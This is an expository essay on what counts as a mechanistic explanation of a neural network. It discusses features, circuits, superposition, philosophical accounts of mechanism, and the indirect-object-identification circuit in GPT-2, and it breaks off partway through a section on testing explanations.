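# What Counts as a Mechanistic Explanation of a Neural Network

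## What are features and circuits, and what are they meant to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying its internal parts and showing how they produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers write only the procedure that trains this function. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network can therefore work well without anyone, including its makers, being able to explain how.

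Most explanations in the field name features and circuits. Both words need some background on what is inside a network.

### Weights, activations and two experiments

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this last step a ReLU, and newer networks use smoother versions of it. Suppose a neuron in a spam filter has two inputs, the number of exclamation marks in an email and the number of times the email mentions the recipient's name. The multipliers are 2 and −3, and the constant is −1. For an email with four exclamation marks and one mention of the name, the neuron computes $2 \cdot 4 - 3 \cdot 1 - 1 = 4$ and outputs 4. For an email with one of each, the total is −2 and the output is 0.

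The multipliers and the constant are weights, and they stay the same for every email. The 4 and the 0 are activations, which the network recomputes for each email.

Training sets the weights. Say the first email came from an excited friend, so the right output was 0 and the error was 4. A common training rule subtracts from each weight the error times that weight's input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the weight of 2 becomes $2 - 0.01 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 = 1.84$, the weight of −3 becomes −3.04 and the constant becomes −1.04. The same email now scores 3.28, which is slightly closer to 0. After billions of such steps the weights work, though no person chose any of them.

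Large networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer works on what earlier ones computed. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Neurons read that list and add to it. Attention heads, the other main part, move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from each in proportion to its relevance.

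Researchers can inspect all of these numbers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Two experiments recur throughout the field. The first, ablation, removes a part, or fixes its activation at a neutral value, to see what changes. In the spam filter with its original weights, setting the name count to zero raises the first email's score from 4 to 7, so the mention of the name had lowered the score by 3. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

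Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a later part of the filter marks an email as spam whenever the neuron's output is above 2. If we run the filter on the first email but replace the neuron's output of 4 with the 0 from the second email, the verdict changes from spam to not spam. This shows that the difference between the two emails affected the verdict through this neuron, which is obvious in advance with one neuron but not with several hundred thousand.

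### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network, that fire on curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, so as the image rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next starts. A curve at a particular angle is an example of what researchers mean by a feature. The paper calls features the fundamental unit of neural networks and says they correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron.

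Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network (the neuron) and for something in the input (the curve). Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A researcher may be confident that a model registers the mood of a film review without knowing where, or may find a direction that clearly matters without knowing what it stands for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates for the vehicle, including neurons, directions, the units that a sparse autoencoder learns (discussed below) and the nodes of a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

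In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and found none satisfactory. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If it has to be a concept people understand, the definition excludes any unfamiliar chemical pattern that a protein-folding network may have discovered. They worked with a third definition, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It also makes a claim about one network depend on a larger network that may never have been trained. Deep learning theory has an exact definition of feature learning, but *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) concedes that it is hard to interpret. In practice, most researchers use a looser definition, roughly "a property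 of the input that the network represents internally, often as a neuron or a direction". This is good enough for studying curve detectors, but less useful for deciding whether somebody has found all the features in a model.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form a five-by-five grid. The positive weights trace a curve across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand, using only their understanding of this pattern, and got artificial curve detectors that behaved much like the originals.

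The meaning of "circuit" has since narrowed. *Zoom In* uses the term for any connected piece of the network that someone chooses to study. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the minimal subgraph responsible for a given task, so researchers must specify a task before they can look for a circuit.

### Neurons with several meanings

One neuron in InceptionV1 fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

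The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

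Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a check for its neighbour returns $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ instead of 0. Adding a negative constant and then applying a ReLU can remove a false signal that small. When several features are active together, the false signals can add up, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are rarely active.

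Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model must split its prediction among three words in the others, and its average cross-entropy loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two situations, the prediction is always split between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

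Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of the first as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active feature $i$ is on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_i$, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features. They took no position on whether the model is really made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Researchers are again arguing about whether an explanation should name learned features as its parts instead of neurons.

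### From 2020 to the present disagreement

People studied the insides of neural networks well before 2020, but *Zoom In* gave the current programme its vocabulary and its ambition. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers and compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. testingthewaters (2026) quotes this comparison in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Circuit studies in language models followed, including work on how models continue a repeated sequence and how they pick the right name to finish a sentence. After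 the papers on superposition and sparse autoencoders, much of the effort moved from neurons to learned features. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting these features from models with billions of weights.

Researchers now disagree about how much explanation is possible and how much is needed. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe the ambitious hope as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to nearer goals, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Others have become more hopeful. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original example of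 superposition in *Zoom In*, which he had helped to find, was a misreading, and that most neurons have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But an explanation can be long even when its parts are legible. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons must be kept on each token to leave a model's predictions almost unchanged, and found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family required about twenty times as many as the smallest.

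### "Explain this network" is not yet a question

How long an explanation must be depends on what it is meant to explain. Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism typically begins with specifying a phenomenon, and a single model has many. For example, Qwen3-8B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers "Who are you?" with a reply that begins "I am Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud".

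The narrowest target is this one output on this one prompt. Even here, a researcher has to choose a contrast, such as why the model wrote "Qwen" rather than another assistant's name, or why it wrote "I am" rather than "My name is". The answers may involve different parts of the model, and a researcher who patches activations has to choose the second run to fit one of these contrasts.

One could also try to explain what the model does across a set of prompts, such as a hundred phrasings of the question in several languages. Someone has to choose which prompts to include, and that choice may well change the relevant circuit, for example if some prompts first tell the model to play a pirate.

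A general capability comes with no such list. Qwen3-8B can speak as different characters, including the helpful assistant, and an explanation of that ability has to hold for characters nobody has tried yet. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between earlier interpretability work, which tried to explain why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model solves a general class of problems.

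Finally, one can ask how the capability arose in training. This question is about how the weights changed over time and which text changed them, so even a complete wiring diagram of the finished model might not answer it. Conversely, someone might show that a certain batch of training conversations taught the model to call itself Qwen without knowing which neurons represent the name.

Besides a target, an explanation needs a standard of success, because one can describe, predict or control a behaviour without explaining it. The *Neuron Persona Library*, for example, pushed the contribution of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up, then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. The push was between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical size of the model's whole running list of numbers at that layer. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220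 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

This gives a striking amount of control over the model. The catalogue of replies also describes what the model does, though another AI model assigned the labels and no human checked them. It even allows some prediction, since 536 of 580 clear cases came out the same when the makers reran them in three slightly different computing set-ups. But none of this explains why the model says it is a virus. The makers found the neuron by trying all of them, on one prompt, with a very hard push. What neuron 271 does in an ordinary run, when the model calls itself Qwen, remains unknown. Prediction alone is even easier, because with no push and no randomness in the choice of words, anyone who has seen the model's answer once can predict it the next time without knowing anything about neurons.

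Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's *mechanisms* to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This would exclude the smallpox case, because the prediction or control has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. The definition seems right, but it depends heavily on what "mechanism" means, which philosophers of science were trying to define long before anyone applied the word to neural networks.

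## What makes an explanation mechanistic?

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to provide, even for something as ordinary as an electric kettle switching itself off when the water boils. In most kettles, steam travels down a channel to a small strip made of two metals. One expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends and pushes open a switch.

### Four accounts of explanation

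The dominant view in the mid-twentieth century, set out by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, was that explaining an event means deriving it from laws. For the kettle, the law is that metals expand when heated, each at its own rate. This law and the starting conditions (hot steam, a two-metal strip and a switch beside it) logically imply that the switch opens.

But many derivations explain nothing. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* recalls three standard problems, which the kettle can illustrate. One can derive that the steam was hot from the bent strip and the same law, but the bending did not heat the steam. It is also true that such kettles switch off when left-handed people fill them, so one can derive that this kettle will switch off when a left-handed person fills it, but handedness is irrelevant. Finally, "it switches off because kettles like this switch off" is a valid derivation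 that only restates the question.

Philip Kitcher developed a second account in the 1980s, in which explanations unify facts by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns of reasoning. The bending strip also explains how oven thermostats and some fire alarms work, so someone who understands it has fewer separate facts to accept. Superposition has a similar appeal because one hypothesis covers polysemantic neurons in both image and language models. But a pattern that holds widely can still be wrong about a particular case, as the bending strip would be for a kettle that uses an electronic sensor.

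On James Woodward's 2003 account, causes make a difference to their effects. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided the change does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. Woodward calls such a change an intervention. The lid of a kettle makes a difference because propping it open lets the steam escape, and the kettle keeps boiling. The indicator light goes out whenever the power cuts off, but removing the bulb does not change when the power cuts off. Ablation and activation patching are interventions in roughly this sense. They can show that something matters without showing how, just as one can discover the lid's effect without taking the kettle apart.

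The fourth account requires an explanation to describe a system's internal workings. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end state. In the kettle, the entities are the water, steam, channel, strip and switch, and the activities are boiling, flowing, bending and pushing. The organisation matters too, because the same parts in a heap would not switch the kettle off. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* developed this approach for neuroscience.

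These accounts overlap. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) points out that earlier philosophers hoped to define causation in terms of mechanisms, while most "new mechanists" take an account of causation from elsewhere, often Woodward's, and use it to connect a mechanism's parts. So a mechanistic explanation of a network usually consists of many difference-making claims, organised into a route from input to output.

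### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

Many parts of a kettle have nothing to do with how it switches off. Craver uses a test called mutual manipulability to identify the parts that belong to the mechanism for a behaviour. A part belongs if changing it can change the behaviour, and if changing the behaviour can change what the part does. It is unclear how anyone could meet the second condition, since the way to change the behaviour of a whole seems to be to change its parts. Franklin-Hall describes Craver's more workable reading, which is to set the inputs to the whole so that it produces the behaviour, then see whether the part responds.

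The kettle's metal strip passes both halves of the test, because clamping it stops the kettle from switching off, and boiling the water makes the strip bend. The indicator light fails the first half, since the kettle still switches off without it. The screw that holds the strip in place passes the first half, since the kettle would not switch off without it, but fails the second because it does the same thing whether or not the water boils.

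Now suppose a language model reads "blue fork seven lamp blue fork seven" and predicts "lamp". A researcher suspects one attention head. At the second "seven", this head seems to look back to the word that followed the first "seven" and copy it. Researchers call such a head an induction head. Craver's test would go as follows:

1. Fix the target behaviour. Here it is that, on lists of random words that repeat, the model gives a high probability to whatever came next the first time.
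2. Change the head and watch the model. The researcher could replace the head's output with its average over unrelated text and see whether the probability of "lamp" falls. Or they could patch in its output from a run where "door" replaced "lamp", and see whether the prediction moves towards "door".
3. Change the input and watch the head. Give the model one list that repeats and another that does not, and check that the head looks back to "lamp" only when "seven" has occurred before.
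4. Count the head as a component only if it passes both steps 2 and 3.

An attention head is like the indicator light if its attention tracks repetition but removing it changes nothing, and like the screw if it adds the same numbers to every text. Step 2 may miss a real component if a second head takes over when the first is removed.

The bigger difficulty is that the test is too easy to pass in a neural network. Almost any ablation changes the probability of "lamp" slightly, and almost every activation differs between two prompts, so the test, taken literally, would count most of the model as part of the mechanism. Mutual manipulability doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count, so researchers have to decide that themselves.

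Philosophers have also objected that Woodward's interventions apply to causes and effects, whereas a part does not *cause* the whole to which it belongs. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded by replacing the test with "matched interlevel experiments" and treating a component as something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this preserves the spirit of the original. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* accepts that the revision removes the incoherence, but argues that it leaves only ordinary causal mediation, with nothing distinctive about parts and wholes. That may be a loss for a general theory of mechanisms, but it seems harmless for the attention head, because the researcher wanted to know whether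 the head causally mediates between the repeated words and "lamp".

### Sketches, possibilities and actual mechanisms

Mechanists call an incomplete account a sketch. "Something detects that the water is boiling, and then something cuts the power" is a sketch of the kettle, because each "something" stands for a part that hasn't been identified.

A how-possibly account describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually account describes the mechanism that does produce it. For example, a thermostat in the base could switch the kettle off when the water reaches 100 °C. But with the lid open, the real kettle keeps boiling even though the water still reaches 100 °C, so the thermostat account is only a how-possibly account.

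"Sketch" describes how much an account leaves out, and "how-possibly" describes how well the evidence supports it, so an account can be one without being the other. A detailed wiring diagram of the imaginary thermostat is a how-possibly account but not a sketch. "Steam somehow trips the switch" is true, but it is a sketch because it leaves out how the steam does this.

In interpretability, a program written to solve the same task as a network is a how-possibly account of the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, regard the hand-built curve detectors from the previous section as a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That judgement would be too generous if the copied detectors were the only evidence, since similar behaviour shows only that the algorithm is sufficient. But Olah's team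 had first read the pattern off the trained weights, which supports the how-actually reading. They also tested a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects, and ruled it out by showing the neurons artificial curves with different colours and fills.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the philosophy of explanation to define which research counts as mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, an explanation of a network must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that research outside the definition may be just as valuable.

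"Model-level" excludes explanations of the larger system around a network. Strictly speaking, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The rule that picks one token, the tools the model can call and any other models it works with belong to the system. So an explanation that relies on reading a model's written reasoning does not qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction reflects the history of the field and that whole systems could be studied mechanistically. The restriction also makes explanations less useful, because people mostly deal with systems. If an assistant gives a wrong answer because its search tool returned the wrong page, the model-level explanation may be accurate without identifying the source of the error.

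An ontic explanation names only things that are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a causal chain, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. The requirement also excludes useful fictions and rules of thumb. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a language model is really made of the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. If it is not, explanations in terms of those features are not ontic, however well they predict.

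Philosophers also use "ontic" in another sense. As Hochstein explains, some hold that the mechanism in the world *is* the explanation, so the warming planet itself explains rising seas. Others reply that explanations answer questions, which only people's descriptions and models can do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition does not depend on which side is right, because a description can qualify as long as what it describes exists.

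"Causal-mechanistic" does the most work. It requires a continuous chain from cause to effect, and excludes three other kinds of explanation:

- Statistical explanations, which cite whatever changes the probability of the outcome, as when shark attacks predict ice cream sales.
- Explanations by purpose, such as "the kettle switches off so that it won't boil dry".
- Explanations by law. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" fails, while "its atoms vibrated harder and moved further apart" passes.

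The smallpox neuron also fails this requirement. Raising neuron 271's activation intervenes on a real part of a model, but nobody has traced the steps from the neuron to the word "virus". However, a strict reading of "continuous" would also rule out every sketch, including most published circuits, so continuity works better as an aim than as a condition for counting as mechanistic.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss "falsifiable" separately, but it presumably excludes accounts that fit any result. The claim "this head helps with language" is hard to refute, whereas "this head copies the word that followed the current word last time" is wrong if the head attends elsewhere when words repeat.

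### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also defend their Explanatory View Hypothesis, according to which mechanistic interpretability is a principled way to understand networks because trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They call the ideal version of such an explanation the ur-explanation, which accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has actually learned.

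On this view, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if the intermediate values $\mathbf{s}_i$ it predicts at each layer $i$ also closely match the model's activations $\mathbf{x}_i$, across a chosen set of inputs. The thermostat story is behaviourally faithful to a kettle with its lid shut, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it gets the intermediate steps wrong.

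Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the hypothesis by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous. Successful theories predict things nobody had observed before, which would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth. So the theories are probably approximately true, and the entities they mention probably exist. Networks also predict well on new data, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the networks' internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation.

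A network that predicts well on new data must have picked up some regularity, and this much of the argument seems right. A sceptic could reply that there is no miracle to explain, because training adjusts networks until they predict well. But that explains only why they fit the training data, not why they also do well on new data.

The step from "some regularity" to an explanation inside the network is much weaker. Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a successful image model, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers traced this to neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP had learned that words and pictures go together in images on the internet, which is a real regularity. But its success did not show that it had separated apples from the word "apple", let alone how it classified images. Ayonrinde and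 Jaburi themselves acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty heuristics.

The paper also concludes from the "no miracles" argument that ur-explanations are unique. But predictive success cannot establish uniqueness, since two networks can predict equally well by different methods. Even for a single network, several high-level descriptions might match the same activations. Elsewhere, the paper says that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of whoever wants it. The two claims are compatible if there is one structure with many useful descriptions, but then the structure may be no more than the full computation.

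The full computation is a problem for the definition. A complete record of every multiplication matches every activation perfectly, so it is maximally faithful as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and reject it as too long to be illuminating. That is reasonable, but it means that faithfulness needs a separate requirement of brevity or usefulness. Faithfulness is also well defined whether or not networks contain ur-explanations, because the definition only compares an explanation's predictions with activations, which exist either way. Researchers can therefore use the notion without accepting the hypothesis that networks contain ur-explanations.

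The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is bolder. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. The threat to both is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which no human could ever grasp.

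They acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They also leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined, so it is hard to know what would refute the principle. They do offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently general intelligence can understand any other. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. Given enough time, a person with a pencil could carry out every step of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic without learning why it calls itself Qwen.

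Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a human-readable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. An explanation can meet this condition and still be too long to read. For a model with 8 billion weights, an explanation whose length is the square root of that number has about 89,000 items, the length of a long book. One whose length is the 0.9th power has about 820 million, and reading it at one item per second would take 26 years without sleep.

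Kästner and Crook give a more modest reason for optimism: biologists have repeatedly invented new concepts for unfamiliar systems. This is some evidence that people can stretch their concepts, but little evidence of how far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak principle a precondition for the field's success. That is true if success means understanding most of what a model does, but someone could still explain curve detection well in a network that was otherwise incomprehensible.

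### Are networks mechanisms at all?

Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers use each method to answer one narrow question, such as which words in an email most affected a spam filter's decision. In a mechanistic programme, researchers would instead coordinate three activities: decomposition (breaking a capacity into simpler ones), localisation (finding the parts that perform them) and recomposition (rebuilding the system from what they have learned). Kästner and Crook hope this will yield "holistic" explanations, which describe a network's whole functional organisation.

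Their main example, the curve circuit, is less than holistic because it accounts for only roughly 1% of InceptionV1's 5 to 6 million weights. Still, its investigators could describe the algorithm in a few sentences, which is impressive compression for a circuit with more than 50,000 weights.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza endorses the same three activities but worries about whether a network is a genuine mechanism. Mechanisms in biology consist of physical things, whereas an artificial neuron is a mathematical abstraction and the same network can run on different chips. Rabiza answers that explanations of networks can count as mechanism sketches, which deliberately leave out the hardware. He also compares networks to Turing machines, mathematically defined computers whose parts have functions and an organisation even if nobody builds one.

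This worry applies to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition too, since they describe ontic explanations as consisting of real, *physical* entities, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the definition. When a researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, the output changes in the same way whichever chip runs the model. The neuron's effect therefore seems real enough to be part of an ontic explanation, even though it doesn't depend on a particular piece of hardware.

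Rabiza is also more cautious about large networks. He suggests that many may resist decomposition because each part's behaviour depends on so many others, and that small, local mechanisms may be the best researchers can hope for. Kästner and Crook reply to similar worries that decomposability comes in degrees, and that researchers can only learn how decomposable a network is by seriously trying to decompose it. The disagreement is largely empirical, and finding curve detectors in an early part of one image model is not enough to settle it.

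Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has a single correct division into parts, which they call the One True Decomposition. For example, sparse autoencoders of different sizes split the same activations into coarser or finer features. On their view, this may be no more of a defect than biologists studying both organs and cells, though researchers often treat it as one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a unique ur-explanation. They also resist the contrast between mechanisms and behaviour that motivates much of the field, because patterns of error on unusual inputs can help show which algorithm a model is using.

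### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall's objection is that the new mechanists have not said which causes, parts and levels a good explanation should cite. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end after exposure to it at the other. The textbook explanation cites receptors, channels in the cell membrane and flows of charged atoms. She constructs three rivals, all of which describe organised parts that change in regular ways:

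- One says that the cell membrane vibrates on exposure and that release follows. The vibration does happen, but it is a side effect. This is a causation error.
- Another divides the cell into four quarters, each of which changes the state of the next. The causal claims are true, but the parts are arbitrary. This is a carving error.
- A third describes every atom. This is a zooming error.

Mechanists agree that these are bad explanations, but Franklin-Hall argues that their criteria do not exclude them. Some mechanists say that causes are "activities" but decline to say what activities have in common. Craver says that good parts are detectable in several independent ways, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. But a quarter of a nerve cell meets all four criteria. It also passes the test of mutual manipulability, because damaging the quarter stops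 the cell from working and stimulating the cell makes the quarter respond. Saying that explanations should go just one level down does not help either, because that level consists of the mechanism's components, and mechanists have not yet said what makes something a component.

The same objection applies to language models. If we divide a 32-layer model into four blocks of eight layers, ablating any block ruins the prediction of "lamp", and changing the prompt changes what every block does. Each block therefore passes Craver's test, but "block one changes block two, which changes block three" explains almost nothing, even though it is a true causal story. The record of every multiplication has the opposite problem of being too detailed.

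When choosing which parts to name in an explanation, biologists can use those their field already accepts. Franklin-Hall considers this an evasion, because it reports what scientists do without explaining why they are right. Interpretability researchers have no agreed set of parts to use, since they still disagree about whether to name neurons or learned features.

The mechanists' best reply, which draws on Woodward, is that an explanation should cite the details that make a difference to the target behaviour and omit the rest. Franklin-Hall calls this their most promising answer to where an explanation should stop, though she disputes it in separate work. The atoms in a kettle's strip could sit in slightly different positions without affecting the switch, so the explanation can leave out their exact positions. The reply also helps rule out arbitrary divisions into parts. The four-block explanation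 predicts that the model will fail without block two. The attention-head explanation predicts this too if the head is in that block. It also predicts that the model will output "door" if "door" replaces "lamp", and that the model will have nothing to copy if the first "seven" is removed. A defender of blocks could match these further predictions only by describing what happens inside the block, which means describing the head.

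This lets researchers compare the parts they have thought of, but it doesn't find the parts for them or set a threshold for how large an effect must be to count. If removing a neuron lowers the probability of "lamp" from 0.90 to 0.89, the neuron makes a difference, but whether to mention it depends on what the explanation is for. Williams and colleagues are right that purposes matter here. Once researchers have chosen the target behaviour and the size of effect that counts, however, an experiment can determine whether a particular head has that effect, regardless of their preferences.

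## How can an explanation be tested on the network?

An experiment can show that an attention head affects a prediction, but this is a much weaker claim than an explanation of how the network makes that prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between showing that information is present in a network, that the network uses it, that a certain part affects the behaviour, what that part does, how the parts fit together, and whether all this holds under other conditions. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next, and every claim depends on how researchers measure.

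### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied circuit in a language model is a good case for judging how strong each kind of evidence is. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

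The main measure was the logit difference, which here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

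A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that they said carry out this algorithm.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first one and record its position |
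| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", look back to the word after the first one, which gives its position by another route |
| S-Inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | At the last word, pick up this information and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the last word, look back to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Look back to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
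| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the replacement activation only along chosen paths. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, so no name was the obvious answer.

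### Information can be present without being used

Researchers often show that information is present in a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's activations. But a probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. Hu and colleagues point to human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

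To show that a network uses some information, one can change the information and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name: which name it is, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. With an unrelated name but the right position, it was 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position, it was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried fairly well:

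$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is inverted, and $t$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The model uses both signals but relies more on position.

To find where the signals come from, Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered that signal in the S-Inhibition heads. Altering only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So these earlier heads supply the position, and the name must arrive by some other route.

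### Removing a part can hide its importance

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers made up for the loss. That small drop alone would make the heads that contribute most directly to the answer look almost irrelevant.

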